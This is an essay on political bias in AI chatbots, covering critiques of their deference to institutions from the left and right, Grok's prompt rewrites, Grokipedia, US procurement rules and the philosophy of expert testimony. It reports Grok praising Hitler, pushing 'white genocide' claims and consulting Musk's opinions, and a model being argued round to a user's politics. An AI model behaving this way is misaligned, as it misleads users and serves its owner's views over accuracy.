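This is a preference for whatever exists, which is different from a preference for capitalism. A model with this habit might advise one country against nationalising its railways and another against privatising them. It might also be more willing to tell one town to keep fluoridating its water than to tell another to start, although the health agencies give both towns the same advice. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggested that favouring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in recipes or home heating, and none of their dilemmas involved a different economic system.

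There is also evidence against Zuckerman's claim that a model's outlook is very hard to change. His main example was Elon Musk, whose company xAI struggled to make its chatbot Grok agree with him and had to keep rewriting its system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Krugman also wrote about Musk's difficulties in *The Road to MechaHitler*. But when the Washington Post tested chatbots on political questions in June 2026, 33% of Grok's answers leaned right, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's and none of Gemini's or Claude's, according to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026). Apparently, an owner can at least partly change a model's political balance.

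Changing a model's factual beliefs may be harder. Zuckerman cites a study in which Grok and four other models agreed on almost every factual claim, including that humans are changing the climate. Shared training text may therefore determine what models treat as true more firmly than which political arguments they favour.

Hegemony also requires people to accept what they hear. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites a small study in which many habitual AI users worried about political bias in the news but considered chatbots neutral. But Sean Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College, said in a comment on the Post's test that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral.

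An older objection is to the concept itself. Sau (2024), in *Hegemony and crisis*, discusses the critic Beasley-Murray, who insists that ruling ideologies stop mattering in a crisis and that habit and domination keep people obedient. On this view, a warehouse worker may put up with a bad schedule because the rent is due, whatever a chatbot has told her about fairness. These objections don't refute Zuckerman's account of whose text the models learn from, but there is little evidence that a shared outlook in the models leads to consent among workers.

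Zuckerman's remedy is to help other communities build their own models. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media recruited 2,500 speakers, who recorded 300 hours of their language in ten days. It used the recordings to build a transcription tool that is 92% accurate. He concedes that the broadcaster's archive is probably too small to train a large language model with current methods.

### Who gets called moderate

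From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), an essay on a British left-wing blog, replies to a Financial Times columnist who welcomed chatbots because they nudge people towards moderate, expert-aligned views. The blogger objects that "moderate" and "expert" are different things. On climate change, newspapers and broadcasters produced a moderate position by balancing scientists against lobbyists, and that position was far from the experts' view. The word "moderate" comes from the Latin for "controlled", and the blogger thinks control is what centrists really like about chatbots.

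On this account, centrists value marginalising views outside a narrow range, and some of those views may be right. The blogger adds that several left-wing "conspiracy theories" have recently proved true but doesn't name any, so it is hard to judge how often the centre has wrongly dismissed such views.

The distinction between moderate and expert is sound. It also weakens the blogger's case, because a chatbot that had deferred to climate scientists would have given answers to the left of many newspapers. Deferring to credentialed institutions makes an answer more centrist only where the institutions are themselves centrist.

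For *Senso comune artificiale* (2025), Murru and Selva asked ChatGPT and Claude about surrogacy in November 2024, soon after Italy had made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate mother even abroad. They posed as a man or a woman, and as right-wing, left-wing or neither. Both chatbots began with the law. When the user posed as left-wing, ChatGPT called the position of some academics and bioethicists "intermediate" and used it to support a cautious dialogue. Both chatbots presented the left mainly as its established parties, which seemed to manage a debate more than hold a principle. Only users posing as left-wing women received arguments about women's freedom that explicitly mentioned feminism.

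This is roughly what policing the centre would look like, with the experts in the middle and the left reduced to its most institutional part. But the researchers ran each prompt only once, on models that are now old, and Italian academics may really have held an intermediate position. A stronger test would take two proposals with equal public support, one for more public ownership and one for less, and count how often a model called each "radical" or "controversial".

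Left-wing critics often expect chatbots to repeat Western governments' views on war. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, reports instead that major AI platforms, when asked about international conflicts, cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries most of the time. The finding depends on what the think tank counts as propaganda, and a citation does not prove that the answer adopted the source's view. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots draw only on official Western views. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* suggests that this happens because many trusted American news sites block AI tools while authoritarian states write material for them. But foreign state media are also official sources, so the finding won't reassure an anti-war critic who distrusts every government.

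The charge that chatbots exclude the left is about their default answers, so defenders do not rebut it by pointing out that chatbots readily make left-wing arguments. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle*, describes a video in which the senator asked Claude what AI was all about and it replied, "Money, senator. It's fundamentally about profit." But Sanders is a leading socialist and asked in his own name, and *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of models' environmental attitudes, found that their answers shift towards whatever ideology the user states. Someone who has never met the socialist argument will not know to ask for it.

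The other reply is that chatbots already lean left. In the Post's test, 80% of ChatGPT's answers and 43% of Claude's leaned left, while 93% of Gemini's were balanced. Zuckerman agrees that models are probably to the left of the average American voter, as many journalists and academics are. These results are strong evidence against the claim that chatbots favour the right. They are weaker evidence about how chatbots treat socialism, because a model can repeat the Democratic Party's case on every issue without mentioning public ownership. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, similarly said of the Post's results that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond partisan politics (Hindi, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

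### Owners and official sources

Budak's point about company decisions leads to the argument from ownership, which has a precedent in the study of newspapers. In *Manufacturing Consent*, Herman and Chomsky (1988) proposed that American news passes through five filters: concentrated ownership, advertising, reliance on official sources, organised complaints known as "flak", and anticommunism. The sourcing filter covers governments, businesses and the experts they fund and approve. Cromwell, in *The Propaganda Model*, explains that economic necessity draws the media towards powerful suppliers of information. This doesn't require anyone to lie, and Herman and Chomsky thought that journalists often worked with complete integrity and were even objective within the limits the filters set. In November 1984, for example, the American press reported urgent government claims about a shipment of MiG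 fighters to Nicaragua without asking why government material came first.

A similar process could operate in a chatbot without any instruction to trust the government, because raters can quickly check an answer against official text. The ownership filter also has a parallel, since very few organisations can afford to train a leading language model. Herman and Chomsky note that rising start-up costs helped to kill off the radical press in Britain, where a national weekly cost less than £1,000 to start in 1837 and a new London daily cost about £50,000 by 1867.

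There is some evidence that a company's choices affect its model. Flash's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα*, a Greek news report, describes an experiment in which 19 models wrote about 3,991 political figures and then rated how positive their own descriptions were. Western models were more positive about people associated with human rights, and Chinese models about people associated with state stability. Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism and Gemini towards progressive and environmental values. These differences count against the idea that corporate owners impose one outlook. On sustainability, *Greener Than Humans?* found no systematic link between a model's answers and where it came from.

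The best reply to the ownership argument is that outsiders influence models as well. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that state-controlled media can affect models' answers through the training text. Governments don't need to own or regulate an AI company to have this influence, so changing the company's owners would leave it in place. The finding refutes a narrow version of the argument, that everything depends on who owns the AI company, but supports Herman and Chomsky's broader view that whoever can afford to produce a lot of information influences what others repeat.

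Socialists disagree about what public ownership of AI would achieve. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* argues that chatbots are made from everybody's words and should belong to everybody. Sanders has announced a plan to put half of the largest AI firms into public ownership. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a nationalised company. A state-owned chatbot might well give more weight to the health ministry's claims than a private one does.

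The ownership argument holds only for choices the companies make openly. They write the rules on reliable sources, decide which publishers to pay and choose what the search tool retrieves, and the public has no vote on any of this.

### Eight remedies for a labour shortage

An article on ZNetwork, a left-wing website, examines what an early version of ChatGPT wrote about the shortage of skilled workers. ChatGPT blamed an ageing population, low birth rates, economic growth and poor training. It then offered eight remedies, which amount to the following:

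1. Invest in vocational training.
2. Adapt education to the needs of the economy.
3. Encourage qualified workers to immigrate.
4. Keep older people in work and raise the retirement age.
5. Make working hours more flexible.
6. Improve working conditions and pay.
7. Loosen labour law.
8. Raise the birth rate by helping families.

The article calls this almost the entire list of standard neoliberal ideas, meaning ideas that favour markets and deregulation. It quotes the sixth remedy, which concerns pay, but leaves it out when going through the list. The list therefore included one alternative to those ideas, but not others such as stronger unions, industry-wide wage agreements or direct hiring by the state.

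The explanation of the shortage is more revealing than the list because it doesn't mention pay. In textbook economics, a shortage means that employers want more workers than will accept the wage on offer, so a consistent free-market answer would put higher pay near the top. ChatGPT's order better fits the outlook of an employers' association, since it treats the supply of workers as the problem and the wage as given. According to the article itself, many of the occupations with the worst shortages, including childcare and elderly care, are in low-wage sectors.

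This is only one reply, from an obsolete model. Researchers studying current models would need to record each remedy's position in the replies as well as how often it appears, so that they can distinguish remedies a model omits from those it ranks low. If higher pay appeared in 96 of 100 replies but came first in only 4, while collective bargaining appeared in 3, the model would be ranking pay low and usually omitting collective bargaining. The researchers should also vary the question, because "Why can't employers find workers?" and "Why does nobody want these jobs?" could lead to different answers.

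*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the neoliberal charge. The researchers collected published findings on questions where supporters of markets and of government intervention would predict different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. They asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the published result favoured the interventionist view and 59.8% when it favoured the market view. The gap remained when the researchers matched the questions for difficulty. It was largest on healthcare, at 20.2 percentage points, and almost vanished on trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly better on findings that favoured markets.

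Most of these models therefore seem to predict too often that intervention will work, which is the reverse of what ZNetwork alleges. The published findings, which came from leading economics and finance journals, favoured the interventionist side in 57.7% of the cases that matched one view or the other. A model that relies on credentialed economists will therefore often draw on evidence for policies that the left wants.

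A left-wing critic can accept all this and still object to the remedies chatbots list. Lee and colleagues told each model which policy to consider, but someone who asks about a labour shortage leaves that choice to the chatbot. A model might correctly predict how a minimum wage affects hiring and still list higher pay sixth among its remedies. The study also sorted predictions into two camps within ordinary policy debate, with no separate category for an economy in which workers own the firms. The evidence does not fit the charge of a general pro-market bias, but chatbots may still offer too narrow a choice of remedies, and nobody has properly tested whether they do.

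## The criticism from the right

Right-wing critics of default answers often argue, much as Gramsci did, that universities and newspapers teach people what counts as common sense. Unlike critics on the left, many of them think this serves the institutions themselves, along with left-leaning politicians and people who benefit from regulation. Elon Musk and the Trump administration have also tried to get models that answer differently.

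### The Cathedral

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who rejects democracy, calls these institutions "the Cathedral". Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, counts him among the American right's most influential intellectuals and points to his influence on powerful figures in the Trump administration. Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022) quotes his definition of the Cathedral, "journalism plus academia", and his comparison of it to the Church. According to Tablet magazine, Yarvin thinks that the press and universities work with the federal bureaucracy, although no central organisation connects them.

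If he is right, a chatbot that finds a university, a newspaper and a health agency in agreement may be counting one opinion three times. In the earlier example, an agency that endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones raised a resident's confidence from 50% to 75%. If a newspaper with the same record investigates independently and also endorses the claim, the resident's confidence should rise to 90%:

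(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.9

If the newspaper just prints whatever the agency says, its endorsement adds nothing and the resident should stay at 75%.

But 75% is still better than 50%, so overlap between institutions is a reason to count them as fewer sources, not to ignore them. Yarvin's account explains why institutions agree but doesn't show how often they are wrong. They may also agree because they have looked at the same evidence. Sometimes they disagree, as the toxicologists and pediatricians did about fluoride and IQ.

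In January 2026, Yarvin published "Redpilling Claude", an exchange in which he tried to persuade Anthropic's model of his political views. (He popularised the "red pill" from *The Matrix* as a metaphor for discovering a suppressed truth.) If he had to argue Claude out of an opening position, that supports the claim that defaults are not neutral. Claude's later agreement is much weaker evidence that Yarvin is right, because a model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, which by then included many of his arguments. A patient socialist could probably lead the same model in the opposite direction, and in either case a new chat would start from the default again. To learn about the default from such exchanges, researchers would have to push equally hard in each direction and compare how far the model moved.

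### Whether a lean among staff carries over

A simpler argument is that if most professors and reporters lean left, a model that defers to them will probably lean left too. Brookings traces the lean of mainstream chatbots partly to text from Wikipedia and from Reddit, whose users lean left. But Reddit's users need no credentials, so some of the lean may have nothing to do with institutions.

A political lean among staff also does not show that a given finding is false. Dentists who count cavities in Grand Rapids should get the same total however they vote. Researchers' politics is more likely to affect which questions they study, which results reach the newspapers and what words they use. Critics could test for a larger effect by checking whether findings that please the left fail to replicate more often than other findings. If they do, a model should give them less weight. Otherwise, discounting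 them for the researchers' politics would make its answers less accurate.

Lee and colleagues' study of economic predictions complicates the arguments of both sides. Most models overestimated how well government intervention works, which is a left-wing lean of the kind critics describe, but a model that deferred completely to the academic journals in the study would have made fewer of these mistakes.

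### A regulation described as a "value-add"

The free-market version of the criticism is mainly about vocabulary. In a discussion of a health-insurance rule with a writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Claude described a stricter requirement to cover mental health care as a "value-add". The writer objected that every regulation has winners and losers, and that people who don't want this coverage would still pay higher premiums for it.

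Claude conceded the point and offered a more neutral description. It said the rule extended certain obligations to small-group plans that federal law exempts, which would be a gain for some customers and a forced purchase for others. It then blamed its sources, writing that agencies, researchers and journalists mostly describe insurance rules in the vocabulary of the people who benefit from them, calling mandates "protections" and their repeal "erosion".

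Supporters of mandates reply that people who expect to need insurance are more likely to buy it, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose that 20 workers in a group of 100 each expect to need $1,000 of mental health care a year, and the other 80 expect to need $50. If everyone buys the coverage, it costs $240 each. Many of the 80 will decline at that price, and if they all leave, the cost for those who remain rises to $1,000. A mandate might therefore keep affordable coverage available. Claude mentioned this argument but said that both the evidence and the values involved were contested. It was right that the argument does not justify the term "value-add", which assumes a conclusion that supporters could argue for openly.

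The exchange is good evidence that Claude used a loaded term, but it doesn't reliably show why. Claude cannot search its training text for the cause, and it gave its explanation after the writer had suggested a pattern and asked whether it valued some humans less than others. A union official who objected to the phrase "labour market rigidity" might have received an equally fluent confession of bias towards employers. Researchers could instead ask a model to describe 200 rules, once as new proposals and once as candidates for repeal, and count the approving words in each set of descriptions.

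Cato's complaint seems to contradict ZNetwork's, since ChatGPT's answer about the labour shortage favoured employers. Both could be right if models use the official vocabulary of each subject. Health agencies write about patients who need protection, while many reports on skills shortages are about what employers need. A model that copied both would defer to institutions without leaning consistently to the left or the right.

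### Grok's instructions

PolitiFact reported that Musk accused Grok, his own company's chatbot, of "parroting legacy media". xAI responded largely by rewriting Grok's system prompt, which is quicker than retraining the model. According to Fortune (2025), a version from about May 2025 included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

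The earlier wording is close to what a careful critic of deference would want, because it lets Grok trust an institution that has good evidence. Under the July wording, Grok's judgment is set before it weighs the evidence, but only for opinions in the media. The wording does not require Grok to doubt a newspaper's report of a council vote or a health agency's figures on tooth decay.

The results were erratic. Within days Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. On 11 July the company told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and four days later it went back to an earlier prompt. The *New York Times* tested successive versions with questions from an ideology survey. By 11 July, more than half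 of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues (quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025)).

The social network Gab made a more complete change with its chatbot, Arya, which landed at the most conservative end of one quiz's scale in the Brookings tests. Arya also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them.

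After Grok 4 came out in July 2025, users found from its logs that it searched for Musk's opinions when asked about abortion, immigration or the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* notes that the official prompt did not call for this and instructed Grok to consult sources representing all parties. The behaviour fits the definition of deference exactly, since Grok gave weight to Musk's views because they were his. Instructing a model to distrust newspapers does not give it another way to settle disputed questions, and Grok apparently turned to its owner's views instead.

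The Grok 4 prompt reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also included an instruction to trust its "own knowledge and values". The model acquired those in training, partly from the media that Musk wanted it to doubt. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but outsiders cannot be sure they have seen every instruction. The programmer Simon Willison found that a line the company blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear in the published history.

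### How Woke is Grok?

Despite these efforts, Grok continued to agree with its rivals on many factual matters. *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branking* (Dolan, 2025) describes a preprint, *How Woke is Grok?*, by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia. Rayner gave Grok-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Chat ten statements in five opposing pairs. In one pair, the first statement put the Earth's age at 6,000 years and the other at about 4.5 billion. Each model could argue that a statement was true or false, or decline to take a position.

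The models agreed on nine of the ten. All of them, including Grok, accepted that human emissions are warming the climate and that Donald Trump is a "chronic liar". They differed only on whether life is likely to arise quickly on Earth-like planets, which scientists do not know.

This result is smaller than it sounds. The statements came in opposing pairs, so the ten verdicts amount to about five separate judgements, and few people would have expected Grok to support a 6,000-year-old Earth. The study also prompted each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant", so it did not measure default answers. Rayner has conceded that *How Liberal is Grok?* would have been a better title.

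The models might agree because the evidence on these questions is strong, or because they learned from much the same text. Their lower confidence about the origin of life fits both explanations, since the scientific evidence is thin and the text about it is divided. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart suggests another cause: training a model to be honest and harmless pushes it towards scientific consensus and away from language that might be discriminatory, and these goals, he argues, overlap with progressive morality.

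*Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated Grok's politics as xAI's failure to overcome what the model had absorbed from the internet. One commenter doubted that xAI had tried, guessing that Musk had blamed other companies' "wokeness" on deliberate training and assumed that Grok would turn out differently without it. Arya's conservative answers support the commenter's view, because they show that a determined developer can move a model a long way on political questions.

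Evidence from web search helps a little more. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI* relays a finding, discussed by the philosopher Dan Williams, that Grok's verdicts on X posts roughly match those of professional fact-checkers when it can search. Search lets a model use documents it never saw in training, so shared training text cannot fully explain the match. But Grok may find the same newspapers that the fact-checkers read, and critics dispute the fact-checkers' neutrality. A stronger test would give several models raw data from new experiments whose results contradicted what most earlier writers had expected, without naming who collected the data. This would show whether the models respond to the evidence or repeat the expectation in their training text.

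By late 2026, Grok differed from other models mainly on policy and values. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election, and Grok's positions correlated least with the others'. On a scale where +2 was the strongest support, it scored 1.55 for allowing the deportation of dual citizens, against an average of 0.68 for the other five. Its output opposed a third legal gender, which the others' output favoured. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini both leaned towards treating climate change as urgent, but that Grok was less accommodating to arguments for more immigration. xAI has evidently produced a model with different politics. The two models may still agree on climate because the evidence is strong, or because xAI put less effort into changing Grok's position on it.

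### Grokipedia

Musk has also tried to replace one of the sources that models learn from. On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with more than 885,000 articles. Musk called Wikipedia "woke" and promised something more objective, but Grok started from about a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, which it altered and extended, according to Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*. Readers can suggest corrections, but xAI has not published its rules for reviewing them. On Longino's account of objectivity, this is a step backwards, because critics of an article have no public standards to appeal to.

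Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found many errors but thought Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find details in obscure parts of the internet. Those details are a benefit of looking beyond established sources.

Grokipedia's political difference from Wikipedia varies by politician rather than being a uniform shift to the right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 politicians. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that seemed to be written by more conservative authors, and this relationship was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. The most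 liberal politicians' biographies therefore read as further left in Grokipedia. Grokipedia may rely more on what politicians and their supporters say, but Posztos measured how the articles read, not where their claims came from.

Other companies' models have begun to use Grokipedia. Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT αντλεί απαντήσεις από την Grokipedia του Ίλον Μασκ* reports a *Guardian* test in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times while answering just over a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, but not on those where journalists had publicised the encyclopedia's errors. A model that tends to rely on encyclopedias may not distinguish between one that volunteers check and one that another model wrote.

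### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means they put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they do not manipulate answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

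Little of this requires a model to defer less to credentialed institutions. A company could satisfy the demand for scientific inquiry by training its model to follow health agencies and leading journals. The order also allows developers to build in ideological judgements that users can readily find out about, and vendors can comply by disclosing information such as the system prompt. Such disclosure resembles the labels that Fisher and colleagues recommend, and it would answer the complaint that the position behind default answers is hidden.

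It is difficult to decide what counts as a dogma. The order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its description of DEI. Both phrases can carry political assumptions, but researchers can also study whether employers treat identical applications differently based on the applicant's race. An official who classed the whole subject as ideology could object to an accurate summary of that research, putting the two principles in conflict.

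*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), later guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), restated the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. The guidance calls for vendors to provide documents about their models and a way for users to report violations, and agencies may also request bias test results. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

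The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, changed its contract language several times. A March 2026 draft named DEI and asked for commercial efforts to comply. The June draft dropped both and required contractors to "ensure" compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The version that took effect on 19 October requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

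The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. In its memo of 20 October, it calls compliance mandatory and supplies standard contract language, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

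Enforcement therefore depends largely on official judgement. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors are allowed to evaluate their own models. Hickok also objects that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok after civil society groups, including Hickok's own, complained about its answers on the Holocaust and "white genocide". If the government applies the rule mainly to models whose politics it dislikes, developers who want contracts will have a reason to give the government's opinions extra weight. That would be deference to a customer, and a later administration could use the same clause against different ideas.

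## Why deferring to experts can be reasonable

Critics on the left and right object to the sources chatbots rely on, but few of them think that a chatbot, or anyone else, could manage without relying on what others say. Philosophers who defend deference start from the same premise. They ask when a person is right to believe a claim they cannot check, and how that person should choose between experts.

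### Beliefs nobody can check alone

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. If a belief were rational only when its holder had the evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he considers paradoxical.

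Hardwig argues instead that one person can have good reasons to believe that another has good reasons. A resident who trusts a toxicologist about fluoride may be unable to run the studies, judge their methods or even follow the statistics. But she has evidence about the toxicologist, for example that he has studied the subject for years and that his colleagues check his work. Hardwig thinks this makes her belief rational. He also thinks she would do worse by reading up on the subject and deciding for herself, because only someone with the toxicologist's training could tell whether an objection mattered.

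Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years, and one group spent another 60 or so person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion for reasons that concern the expert, such as a financial interest, a lie or pressure from colleagues. Laypeople need such objections more than other experts do, since an expert can examine a biased argument and find the flaw. The class critic's complaint about shared careers and social circles is an objection of this kind, so Hardwig's defence of deference does not rule it out. When experts are divided, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend belief or admit that any choice has no rational basis.

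### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes trust sound blind. A layperson who hears two experts disagree can look for five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

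A listener who cannot judge experts' technical claims can still learn from how they argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the listener has some reason to trust the first, although Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Information about experts' interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

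Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can often check a prediction after the event. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that people with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust. In her method, they assess scientists' expertise, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, then look for a consensus among those who pass. Her scale of expertise runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question, so a physicist's opinion about vaccines would count for little.

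A listener needs no technical knowledge to judge whether someone is willing to answer criticism. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution claims that there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier then repeats the original claim word for word, which any listener can see does not answer the palaeontologist.

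When Anderson tried her method on climate change, a Google search led her to Wikipedia and from there to a survey of published research. In that survey, 75% of the papers accepted that humans were changing the climate, 25% took no position and none disagreed. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement where scientists have not reached a consensus, so a resident who used her method to find out whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre affects IQ would probably have to suspend judgement.

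Levy (2022) is less optimistic in *Bad Beliefs* because people imitate the signs of expertise. Opponents of climate science set up a Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, whose reports copied the format of the official panel's. The American College of Pediatricians, a small group founded by right-wing doctors, issued a statement on gender reassignment surgery that many readers mistook for the consensus of the profession. The much larger American Academy of Pediatrics held a different view. The publisher Elsevier helped drug companies produce promotional material that looked like academic journals.

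Levy still favours deference, because he thinks people who investigate for themselves usually do worse. He came across a book by Rex Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science and papers in reputable journals, and who denies that carbon dioxide contributes to global warming. Levy was sure Fleming was wrong but could not follow the argument well enough to say why. He thinks learning to rebut it would probably take him hundreds of hours. Even most climate scientists would leave the rebuttal to colleagues in the right speciality.

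Levy goes further, arguing that people who reject climate science are often reasoning well too. They defer to those they trust, as everyone must, but misleading signals have led them to bad sources. Worsnip, in a review of *Bad Beliefs*, asks why anyone should give extra trust to their own political side when they might have taken a different side if they had been born into another family. He thinks that people who cannot tell which source is reliable should suspend judgement.

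If Levy is right, showing that deference is rational does little to justify a chatbot's answers, since someone who deferred to Fleming could be just as rational. A defender of the default answer also needs evidence that the chatbot's sources are reliable.

### Eleven experts and one report

Agreement among experts can be much more reliable than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet published the first result of this kind in 1785, for groups deciding a yes-or-no question by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem assumes that the members are competent and independent. Roughly, this means that each member is right more than half the time, and that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

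Suppose that eleven independent experts are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are. To find how often this happens, add up the chances that exactly six, seven, and so on up to eleven are right:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of eleven. The majority is right about 75% of the time, although no expert is right more than 60% of the time. If each expert were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right even less often, about 25% of the time.

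Now suppose that half the time all eleven repeat the same report, which is also right 60% of the time. On those occasions they are worth no more than one expert:

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 ≈ 0.68

Adding more experts cannot make up for the copying. Even a million experts who repeated the report half the time could not be right more than 80% of the time, because they would all be wrong whenever the report was. Twenty-one fully independent experts would be right about 83% of the time.

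According to Goldman, a further expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to accept a colleague's true beliefs than the false ones. In the earlier example, an agency's endorsement raised a resident's confidence from 50% to 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. If a university then endorses 80% of the agency's claims, whether true or false, its agreement leaves the odds at 3 to 1. If it endorses 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones, its agreement doubles the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The university can do this without repeating the agency's research if it checks the reasoning well enough to catch some mistakes.

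Levy thinks experts usually meet this condition, because people rarely repeat a claim without considering whether it is plausible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between independence and competence. For instance, shared textbooks and data can make every expert more competent but also lead them all to the same mistake. A resident who counts the associations that endorse fluoridation therefore learns little until she knows how many of them examined the studies themselves rather than relying on another body's review.

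### Whether an expert's word should replace other reasons

Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger form of deference, called preemption, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She writes that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" for believing something, as quoted in Baril's review of the book. She compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but she leaves both out of the decision.

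*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) sets out the main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose that an expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson about 60%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions they will disagree about 42 times, with the expert right in 36 of those cases and the layperson in 6. Unless the layperson can tell which 6 those are, she can expect to lower her score whenever she lets her own opinion outweigh the expert's.

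Zagzebski also cites experiments with rats and people. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest of the time, in no predictable order. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, which makes them right less often:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Lackey replies that the layperson could match the expert's score without preemption, by giving the expert's opinion so much weight that she always adopts it. She could do even better by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong. But to make that exception, she has to use the background knowledge that she would set aside under preemption.

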